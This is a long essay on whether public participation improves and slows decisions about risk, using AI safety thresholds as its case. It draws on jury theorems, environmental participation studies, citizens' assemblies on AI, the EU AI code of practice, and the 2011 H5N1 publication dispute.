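With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With nine such voters, the size of the Cambridge board, the majority is right 73% of the time. The majority of three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time is right 97% of the time, so a crowd of modest ability can match a small expert committee. But the theorem also implies that if each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

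Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose 21 of the 101 voters repeat the same briefing, which is right 60% of the time, while the other 80 judge for themselves as before. Every voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 71%. If 41 voters repeat the briefing, accuracy falls to 60%, no better than the briefing alone. Members of an assembly all hear the same witnesses and read the same papers, so their votes contain far less independent information than the same number of separate judgements would. A committee of experts who trained on the same textbooks has this problem too.

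The other condition, that voters are right more often than not, may fail on technical questions. Many people who watch a model refuse a dangerous request might conclude that it can't help with one, although determined users can sometimes get around refusals. If most voters share that mistake, adding more voters makes the wrong result more certain. The theorem also requires that one answer is correct, so it doesn't apply to how much risk a society should accept, the question on which the case for public involvement is otherwise strongest.

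In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues more broadly that a group's success depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are. Nobody knows in advance which perspectives a problem will need, so she holds that the safest way to get them is to include everyone or a random sample. Her argument draws on a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in which simulated problem-solvers search a circle of random numbers for the highest value. Each solver has a rule for where to look next and starts from the best point its team has found so far. Teams of randomly chosen solvers slightly outperformed teams of the best solvers, because the best solvers used similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

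Page also showed that when a group averages its estimates, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true chance of some harm is 10%, and two people guess 4% and 14%. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. Their guesses are each 5 points from the mean of 9%, so the variance is 25 and the group's squared error is only 1. Averaging does little when people are wrong in the same direction. If the two guess 14% and 18% instead, their average squared error is 40, the variance is 4, and the group's squared error is 36.

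The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem nearly assumes its own conclusion, and that the random teams may have succeeded because of randomness rather than diversity. The model also assumes that everyone recognises a better answer once somebody finds it. That is reasonable when a group is looking for a cheaper way to clean up a polluted site, but nobody can recognise the correct probability of a rare catastrophe on sight. Variety also doesn't have to come from lay people, since a microbiologist, a security engineer and an actuary think differently too. Landemore fairly answers that whoever picks the experts has blind spots as well, but a mixed group doesn't always remove them. The people who argued in Cambridge were very mixed, and they still overlooked deliberate misuse.

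### The record in environmental decisions

Much of the systematic evidence on participation comes from American environmental policy, and the US National Research Council reviewed that evidence in 2008. The review's chapter on results, *The Effects of Public Participation*, found that more participatory processes were associated, on average, with better decisions, greater legitimacy, and greater capacity among people to take part in later decisions. It also found that participation sometimes produced worse results than a less participatory process would have.

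The largest set of cases in the review came from Beierle and Cayford, who examined 239 published case studies. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) describes how researchers screened more than 1,800 studies, then scored each chosen case on over 100 attributes. Pairs of researchers practised on the same cases until they agreed two-thirds of the time, after which usually only one researcher read each case. The outcome-quality score combined eight measures, but few cases contained enough information for any given measure.

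| Measure in Beierle's data | Cases with enough evidence | Cases with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| More cost-effective than the likely alternative | 18 | 9 |
| Some participants gained and none lost | 70 | 48 |
| Participants or authors thought the decision was better | 44 | 29 |
| Better on some other direct measure | 21 | 13 |
| Participants added information | 58 | 49 |
| Participants contributed to technical analysis | 70 | 44 |
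| Participants had innovative ideas | 35 | 29 |
| Participants took a broader view of the problem | 29 | 25 |

About two-thirds of the 172 cases with a combined score rated high. Some contributions were substantial. The US Department of Energy credited a citizens' task force in Fernald, Ohio, with saving taxpayers over $2 billion through its clean-up plan for a nuclear weapons facility. A committee on the Buffalo River pushed for better data on water quality, and ranchers in New Mexico and Arizona devised a scheme that let them graze protected land in exchange for limits on developing their own land.

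These results are encouraging, but they don't show what an AI panel would achieve. Most cases were compared with an alternative that participants or authors had in mind, often only vaguely. The last four measures in the table record what people contributed, on the assumption that some input is better than none, so they can't detect input that made a decision worse. Successful cases may also be more likely to be published, though Beierle examined this bias and thought it had little effect on the main conclusions. More than 80% of the cases concerned a single site or geographic feature, where residents know things that officials don't.

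Most participants weren't really lay people. Among the 112 cases with information on technical skill, only 15% involved groups with little obvious expertise. The Northern States Power Advisory Task Force, for example, included two physicists and a university biologist. These cases are therefore better evidence for adding informed outsiders to an expert process than for giving a technical question to a random sample of the public.

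The form of participation made a large difference. Fewer than a quarter of the processes built on public meetings and hearings were rated highly successful, compared with over 90% of negotiations and mediations. But the National Academies point out that intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving out participants or ignoring issues. An AI company and a few campaign groups could agree on a threshold in the same way, by leaving out everyone who would have objected.

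### Better decisions and better-liked ones

People who enjoyed a process tend to think well of the decision it produced. The National Academies call this a halo effect and warn that much of the evidence consists of participants' own ratings. This makes one of their review's most reassuring findings hard to interpret. Beierle and Cayford judged cases against five goals, including decision quality and trust in institutions, and found that cases that did well on one goal tended to do well on the others, with a median correlation of 0.46. Good processes may achieve several goals at once, or one favourable impression may influence all the scores.

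An experiment by Joseph Arvai, which the review describes, separates acceptance of a decision from its quality. Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a NASA space mission. Some read that experts had made the decision, and others read that experts and the public had contributed equally. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although the two groups ranked the risks similarly. The generator was the same in both versions, so the extra support came from the belief that the public had taken part.

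Studies of real decisions have found similar results. Laura Langbein compared eight rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with affected groups to six that it had written conventionally. Participants rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 dimensions, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but opponents took both kinds to court equally often. In another comparison, people involved in 20 estuaries with participatory planning reported more trust and fairness than people in 10 estuaries without it, but scored worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The estuaries that joined the programme may have been harder to manage, so this isn't strong evidence that participation made cooperation worse, but it does suggest that participants' satisfaction is a poor measure of results.

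Public acceptance has practical value when a decision works only if many people comply, as with masks and isolation in a pandemic. A capability threshold requires only a few companies to comply, and a government can compel them. Public trust matters for a threshold mainly because it makes the rule harder to repeal.

Cambridge may have benefited in this way. Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) states that residents feel protected by the process, and that recent disputes over laboratories have been about nuisance and housing rather than fear. The department is describing its own work, so it isn't neutral, but the companies' behaviour fits its claim. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, describe how the city's biosafety ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, created an unexpectedly friendly environment for business and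 anchored the biotechnology industry there. According to Scheffler, firms came to value local rules because the rules protected their investments from unpredictable public opposition.

A company or government may use participation to gain public acceptance without improving the decision. In Arvai's experiment, telling people about public involvement was enough to raise their support. Anyone who claims that participation made an AI decision safer therefore needs to show how the decision changed, such as through a stricter safeguard or a different cut-off, and why the change was an improvement.

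### Fear, polarisation and capture

Public involvement can also introduce predictable mistakes. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people responded to the odds of losing money but largely ignored the odds of a painful electric shock. The median amount people said they would pay to avoid the shock was $7 when its chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For the same chances of losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18.

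At the Cambridge hearings, scientists who were asked whether there was "zero risk of danger" answered in terms of probability and failed to reassure people. AI catastrophes are vivid and their probabilities are unclear, so a panel might demand zero risk, or might ignore a small probability because it seems unreal. The mayor of Cambridge demanded a guarantee, but after 100 hours of testimony and deliberation, the board accepted some risk in return for safeguards. One board proves little, but its decision is a reason to distinguish a first reaction from a considered judgement.

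Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), object that Sunstein treats disagreements about values as errors of reasoning. They argue that people's fears often express a view of how society should be organised, and that a government discards this view along with the errors when it leaves risk to experts. Sunstein can be right about people's estimates of how likely a harm is, and Kahan and colleagues about people's judgements of how bad it would be. An organiser could ask participants for the two separately and use evidence to correct only the first.

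Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) warns that like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they deliberate together, partly because they hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie later tested this on about 60 people in Colorado. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative.

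In deliberative polls, random samples of people receive balanced briefings and question experts in moderated groups. The National Academies report that these groups were as likely to become less polarised as more polarised. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to answer a survey about paying for tree planting either alone or after a short structured discussion. The discussion made people consider more issues and rely less on their predispositions, but it did not change the average amount they would pay. A mixed membership and a moderator probably remove much of the risk of polarisation, but a company that recruits its panel from enthusiastic users should expect discussion to make them more enthusiastic.

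Capture by organised interests is harder to prevent by design, because they have more to gain from a decision than the average citizen and more money to spend on it. In Beierle's cases, the participants in negotiations were typically professional representatives of interest groups. A lottery stops AI companies or campaigners from choosing an assembly's members, but they can still influence the witnesses and the reading material. Cambridge used no lottery. One official picked the board, and Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, which had campaigned against the laboratory. The unanimous vote to allow the research is some reassurance that no faction controlled the result.

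### Consultation without influence

Even a well-designed process achieves nothing if the decision-maker ignores it. The 2008 review says that agencies should invite participation only if they are committed to letting it inform their actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* highlights the review's warning that participation without this commitment is counterproductive in the long run. The review also says that the power to define the questions is critical.

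Both points apply to an exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in June 2023, with OpenAI as what it called a committed audience. Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans chosen to match the national population completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They voted on pairs of statements and could add their own. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) calls this an alignment assembly, but it was closer to a survey, because participants did not deliberate together before they voted and only six went on to a discussion with OpenAI.

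Of the 136 statements, participants ranked highest the one saying that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The second was that there should be sufficient regulation, and the last was that we should get rid of regulations and let AI run wild. Participants ranked oversight, understanding and governance above every specific kind of risk. They also wrote all of the top five statements, although the organisers had supplied 92 of the 136. This is good evidence for letting people add to the options.

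The organisers limited those options by removing statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That statement is a red line, however impractical, and removing it left participants to choose among ways of going ahead with AI. The organisers had designed the exercise to guide new tests of AI models, but found that people's main concerns went beyond testing.

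Based on the results, the Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies monitor the effects of models after release, test for over-reliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology better, and create lasting forums for public input. OpenAI had promised to join the discussion, consider the report and respond. In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation, but otherwise mostly listed existing work, including a grant programme for democratic input and a network of outside testers. It did not name any threshold, test or release that it had changed because of what participants said. In Cambridge, by contrast, most of the board's recommendations became law within seven weeks of its report.

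## How long participation takes

The Cambridge review board took more than twice as long as planned. Overruns are common in participatory processes, but participants are rarely the main cause. In four well-documented recent cases, participants met for between one afternoon and 21 days, while the whole process took from about ten weeks to more than two years. T in the delay inequality therefore depends mostly on what organisers and officials do before the first session and after the last.

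### Where the months go

A citizens' assembly first needs a mandate, which is a decision to hold it and a promise about what will happen to its advice. Organisers then recruit members and prepare briefings, the members deliberate and draft recommendations, and officials respond.

In Snohomish County, Washington, the steps before the assembly's first session took most of the time. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reports that the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to ask an assembly how local government should use AI. Organisers planned to post invitations in February 2026. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, 40 residents began work on the weekend of May 2. They met for three weekends, and a group of them was due to present the final report to the council on July 8, almost a year after the vote. Mehr Demokratie's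 *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* puts the work at around 40 hours. Both it and local radio count 29 members rather than 40, so some residents may have dropped out.

Recruitment took between 375 and 470 contacts per participant in three cases. The Snohomish organisers mailed 15,000 letters to fill 40 seats. Organisers of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate telephoned around 70,000 people to fill 150 seats, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages before an online deliberation that 447 people attended. Organisers can balance the members by age, sex and region, but they can't easily correct for having only the few people who were willing to come.

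Public participation doesn't have to be slow. Recruiters for the European Commission's latest citizens' panel, on democratic resilience, knocked on doors at 150 randomly chosen locations and finished in 17 days (Mehr Demokratie, *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy*, 2026). The panel then waited almost 15 weeks, over the summer, for its first session on September 18. It met on three weekends about a month apart, and around 150 citizens delivered 23 recommendations at the end of the last weekend, on November 22 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*).

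Outside events can make a convention take longer than planned, as happened in France. President Macron announced the French convention on April 25, 2019, as Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention* recounts, and the members first met on October 4. Involve's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* says organisers planned six weekends ending in January 2020. Strikes postponed the fourth, and the organisers extended the schedule to seven weekends ending in April. The pandemic then delayed the last session until June. The convention took eight and a half months instead of four, although the session dates listed in the Citizens’ Convention on Climate (2020) add up to only 21 days of meetings. A UK climate assembly held during the same period moved online when the pandemic began and finished in four months. It had 108 members and cost £520,000, compared with €5.4 million for the French convention,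 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020).

The official response can take longer than everything before it. IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* reports that Macron first responded eight days after the French members finished, promising to carry out 146 of their 149 measures. The members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, days before a "much-criticised" bill reached parliament, according to *French citizens' climate team judges government in final session* (Morrow, 2021). Parliament did not adopt the resulting climate law until August 2021. In Brussels, a panel on the EU budget finished in May 2025 and heard in February 2026 what the Commission was doing with its advice, according to the European Commission's *Citizens help shape the EU’s long-term budget*. Members of a 2024 panel on energy efficiency waited about two years for a similar meeting, which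 Missions Publiques' *When Citizens’ Recommendations Influence European Policies* describes as a rare and valuable moment of feedback.

| Process | Participants | Preparation | First session to last | Time in session | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Citizens' Convention for Climate, 2019–20 | 150 | 5 months from the announcement | 8½ months | 21 days | First response after 8 days, law after 14 months |
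| European panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | About 150 | 4 months from the start of recruitment | 9 weeks | 9 days | Recommendations handed over on the last day |
| Snohomish County assembly on AI, 2026 | 40 (29 in local reports) | 9 months from the council's vote | Three weekends in May and June | About 40 hours | Report due at the council in July |
| Taiwan's online deliberation on AI and information, 2024 | 447 | 6½ weeks from the expert advisers' meeting | One afternoon | One afternoon | Meeting with companies after 3½ weeks, related law after almost 4 months |

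The preparation times start from different events, so comparisons between them are only rough. Even so, most of the preparation could happen before anyone needs a decision. A government can settle the mandate, recruit a panel and teach its members how AI evaluations work before it knows which model the decision will concern. It can also promise to answer within a set number of days. Only the deliberation and drafting have to wait until there is something to decide.

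Preparing in advance can determine whether participation is worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, participation added 6 units of value, and each month of waiting subtracted 2 if the activity continued. The European panel took six months from the start of door-to-door recruitment to the final recommendations, which would subtract 12. If the members had already been recruited, the nine weeks of sessions would subtract a little over 4.

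The question can also become outdated during a long process. Anthropic revised its safety policy so often in 2026 that an assembly on the Snohomish timetable could have started by considering one version's thresholds and reported after the company had rewritten them several times.

### The fastest case

Taiwan's deliberative assembly is often cited as an example of democracy working quickly. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says that advertisements "were regulated by law only two months after" the assembly. Tang also says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% through 2025, according to official sources.

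The documents suggest a slower and less direct path from deliberation to law. Seven experts met on February 6, 2024, to advise on the reading material, and 447 citizens deliberated online on the afternoon of March 23. The citizens discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information, and whether self-regulation or government supervision was preferable. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four topics, and fraudulent advertising is not one of them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* connects the results to an anti-fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed. Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments* dates the bill's final reading to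 July 12, almost four months after the deliberation. The law took effect on July 31, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) was still issuing the detailed rules in September.

Four months is still fast for a national law. But the government was already working on the bill, so the deliberation may have added support or a few provisions without being the reason the law passed. If the official figure is right, the fall in scams is evidence that the law worked, but little evidence of who deserves credit for it.

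An afternoon also gave people little time to change their minds. In *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, Liu (2024) reports that participants answered knowledge questions more accurately afterwards and found the subject more complex than they had expected. Support for making platforms use new technology to identify AI-generated content rose by only 2.6 percentage points, to 89%. The poll was a useful measure of informed opinion on options the organisers had written, but participants did not have to draft a rule.

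Over three weekends, Snohomish County residents disagreed about what error rate should make the county stop using an AI system. One group proposed stopping if an audit found a rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Thirty-five recommendations won the required 80% support, including one for a permanent oversight board that would classify systems by risk. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition of the work in July.

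The organisers saved time by keeping the subject narrow. One member complained that facilitators cut off discussion of data centres' environmental effects, and a few residents wrote their own recommendations on that subject outside the sessions. Members also did not hear from any county employees, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wondered why they could not question the people who would have to follow their rules.

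### Drafting the European code of practice

The closest precedent for writing frontier AI rules with outside participants is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and set a deadline of May 2, 2025, for the code, three months before companies' legal duties began.

The Commission's AI Office invited interested organisations and individuals to apply, and ran an open consultation that drew about 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on September 30, 2024. They came from AI developers, other businesses, universities, copyright holders' associations and civil society groups, so the process resembled a large stakeholder panel more than a sample of the public.

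Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and risk management inside companies. The chairs wrote the text and the participants commented on it. The first draft appeared on November 14 and the second on December 19. The third came out on March 11, 2025, about a month late. The Commission published the final code on July 10, ten weeks after the deadline and just over nine months after the opening session.

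Companies had pressed for a narrower code, with partial success. The second draft required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made this optional. Civil society groups protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. The final code names only four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires them to consider fundamental rights when they search for other risks. Advocates of outside scrutiny had more success with external testing. Some large developers opposed making it compulsory, but the final code kept the requirement, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where a company can find no qualified evaluator.

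Some participants had more access than others. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups had to rely much more on written comments and on questions that other participants upvoted. A long list of participants is therefore weak evidence of who influenced the text.

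Participation probably caused some of the ten-week delay. A Commission spokesperson said participants had asked for more time to comment, and the chairs had to work through hundreds of submissions after each draft. But large AI companies were also lobbying against the code, and the US government sent the Commission its objections in April 2025. A small expert committee would have faced the same pressure. Even if participation caused the entire overrun, it lengthened the process by about a third, from the planned seven months to a little over nine.

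Despite the overrun, companies' duties still began on August 2, 2025, because the Act had fixed that date whether or not the code was ready. The delay left companies about three weeks to study the final text instead of three months. The shorter notice mattered less because the Commission could not enforce the duties until a year later. A fixed start date limits what anyone can gain by prolonging a consultation.

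### Does participation slow government down?

People who think public participation slows decisions often point to American environmental reviews. Before a federal agency approves a project that could significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement, publish a draft and invite comments. The White House Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 of these statements in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines* (2020). The statements took an average of four and a half years, with a median of three and a half.

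The minimum period for public comment on a draft is 45 days, less than 3% of the average length of a review. Participation takes longer than this, since agencies also consult people at the start and must answer the comments they receive. Still, more than half of the average review was over before the agency published a draft for comment.

*Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) analysed about 41,000 US Forest Service decisions and found that agencies often lost time to small budgets, staff turnover, late information from applicants and the requirements of other laws. Cutting the comment period would fix none of these problems. The paper also found that less rigorous kinds of review did not reliably produce faster decisions.

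Litigation can add years. In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), the Breakthrough Institute studied 387 environmental review cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. The cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the review was published, and the agencies won about 80% of the time. Few reviews reach an appeals court, but agencies write longer documents to protect themselves in case theirs does.

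Public comment and litigation are hard to separate completely, because the threat of a lawsuit gives commenters influence they would otherwise lack. A law on AI thresholds could let people comment without letting every lawsuit suspend the decision, for instance by keeping a safeguard in force while a court considers the case. This would reduce the delay, but it would also remove some of the pressure on the agency to listen.

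Federal rule-making gives a broader test. Agencies usually publish a proposed rule, take comments for a month or two, and then publish a final version with their reasons. Legal scholars have long argued that extra procedures have "ossified" this process, making it so burdensome that agencies struggle to issue rules. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested this claim on a large set of federal rules and found that procedural constraints usually did not stop agencies from acting in a timely way. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), a later study by the same authors, examined the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990 and found only weak evidence of serious ossification.

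Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most of the rules in that study were minor, while ossification mainly affects the few that are expensive and controversial. This objection is strong in the case of AI, since a rule that could stop a company from releasing its best model would be both. Studies of completed rules also leave out the ones that agencies never attempted because the procedure looked too daunting.

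In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 important rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. Its 2012 report, *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting*, found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average, and attributed this to added procedures, shifting priorities, and the extensive evidence that courts require.

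The evidence suggests that a well-run comment period adds weeks or months, and that delays of several years come largely from analysis, lawsuits, staff shortages and political opposition. But participation can add to some of these delays, because it gives the same staff more submissions to read and gives opponents notice and time to organise.

### Preparing the panel in advance

A standing assembly does not need a new mandate for each question. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had one since 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses topics and calls assemblies to discuss them, and the regional parliament must consider the assemblies' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them. The secretariat, the rules and the duty to respond are already in place when a new question arises.

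The European Commission similarly benefits from repetition, because its staff don't have to design the procedure again for each panel. Its *Citizens' Engagement Platform* lists nine panels so far. The panel on emergency preparedness also had 150 members and took almost three months, according to the Commission's *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026). Recruitment for the panel on democratic resilience began the same weekend that the preparedness panel finished.

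A pre-recruited panel shortens the process further because its members agree in advance to meet at short notice, much as jurors do. If the panel met on three consecutive weekends and officials had two weeks to respond, the process would take about a month. A three-weekend format could hardly be much shorter unless members took time off work, and it would leave them little time to read or reconsider between sessions.

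Standing panels have drawbacks too. After a year of briefings, the members know more than the public they are meant to mirror, and they may start to share the assumptions of the people who brief them. Companies and campaigners also have more time to identify and lobby members. Replacing a third of the members every few months would limit both problems while keeping enough experienced people for an urgent question.

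### What AI can speed up

When thousands of people respond to a consultation, reading their answers becomes the slowest step, and AI can remove much of that delay. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) points out that language models can summarise and group contributions at a small extra cost per participant, and that the cost of running models for a given quality of work has fallen roughly tenfold a year. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

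AI can also help a group draft a common position. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested a system that read the members' opinions, proposed a group statement, and revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups agreed more after the process than before. This is good evidence that AI can speed up drafting, but it doesn't show that the statements people prefer are right about a danger.

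Summaries tend to omit the information that matters most for safety. Weinberg warns that automated tools drop uncommon views, make people sound more united than they were, and fit comments in minority languages into the majority's framing. In one of Weinberg's hypothetical cases, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold their concern into a vague category such as "community impact". In a consultation on AI, a summary might similarly obscure comments from a few hospital engineers who know that their systems would take months to repair.

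Human readers can catch some of these omissions by checking a random sample. If 2% of the responses mention a concern, a sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including one. But if only one person in 10,000 has noticed the problem, the same sample has a 2% chance of including that response. Organisers therefore also need tools that flag unusual comments. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified their input so that they can correct it.

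AI does much less to shorten the deliberation itself. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people need time to understand other perspectives and revise their beliefs, and that rushing this process loses what makes deliberation valuable. They would use AI to make information more accessible and leave the thinking to participants. Weinberg similarly worries about organisers who run 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours to meet a government deadline and get a tidy report based on little reflection.

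### Landemore's plan for acting quickly

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore accepts much of the argument about speed. If there were a few years to spare, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, leading to the global citizens' assembly that she, Audrey Tang and Andrew Sorota have proposed. Since there may not be time, she proposes starting with a faster process and replacing its results with those of slower processes as they finish.

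The process has three tiers. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into an interim draft "within months" that keeps regional differences visible. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the reasons the models had given. The third would be local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

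The first tier is technically plausible. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Landemore notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. In 2022, Meta ran online group discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, a small version of the second tier. These examples show that companies can collect opinions quickly, but not how long it would take to agree on the questions, check the summaries or persuade rival companies to cooperate. Similar steps took months in Snohomish and Brussels.

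Landemore acknowledges the risks of using AI companies' models to interpret public opinion. She cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 frontier models, which found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed and tended to represent a narrower range of moral views. Using several models together might produce a record of where their answers differ, but a few companies would still control all of them, and those companies would be summarising public demands for limits on their own products. An independent body could reduce that conflict of interest by holding the raw responses and running its own analysis.

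The draft would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. That is slow for a technology that might need restraining within a year. The proposal would be more useful for AI thresholds if a government or company promised beforehand to treat the interim draft as provisional policy. Participants could set red lines within the first few months by answering the question about what AI should never do, and the later tiers could then revise those red lines while they were in force.

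## Biosecurity: deciding about information that is dangerous to publish

Even a quick process can do harm if it spreads dangerous information. Participants need information to deliberate, but some information would help anyone who has it cause a disaster. Biologists have faced this problem longer than AI companies have, and have tried several ways to address it.

### When true information is dangerous

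In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) classified the risks of spreading true information and warned that people easily overlook them because they are subtler than physical threats. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out a dangerous fact, even one that is already public. A panel can often do its work without seeing dangerous data, but its discussions will almost always draw attention to the danger.

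How dangerous a fact is depends partly on who might misuse it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) considers a discovery that is easy to make. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, they probably know it already, so publishing it does little harm and helps defenders. But if there are many unskilled attackers, publishing it may give them a step they could not manage alone. A fact is also more dangerous when it supplies the hardest missing piece of a plan.

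Openness and secrecy can both backfire. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Secrecy can leave well-meaning researchers unaware of a danger. In 2001 Australian scientists published an unexpected result about a mouse virus, suggesting that smallpox might be made resistant to vaccination. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise do something similar without realising the risk. Critics thought the paper only helped attackers, while some experts credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

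Imposing secrecy late is especially awkward because people learn which paper to look for from the public dispute over whether to suppress it. This happened with bird flu research in 2011.

### The dispute over two influenza papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus transmissible between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result using a different method. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had funded both projects.

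Ehrlich (2014) writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says instead that the journals' editors asked for the review. The board had seats for 25 voting experts, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and for non-voting representatives of 15 federal agencies. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority to block the papers or require changes.

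The board and its working group spent hundreds of hours on the manuscripts, all in closed meetings. In December the board voted unanimously for redaction, meaning that the journals should print the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the members thought that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. They worried less about laboratory accidents during attempts to repeat the experiments. The board's chair explained in a statement, described in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, that the board did not want to keep the details from scientists with a legitimate need for them.

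In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this type of research for 60 days. The next month the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which had more information about how the altered viruses spread. The board met on March 29 and 30, considered the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments, and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

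The board changed its mind for two main reasons. Its members had come to think that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, which is a good reason to publish. They had also found that redaction would not work in practice, which had nothing to do with how dangerous the papers were. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. The compromise failed because nobody had built the system it required, and the three months between the two decisions were too short to build one.

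The research moratorium was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The scientists who declared it extended it and then ended it themselves in January 2013, saying that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

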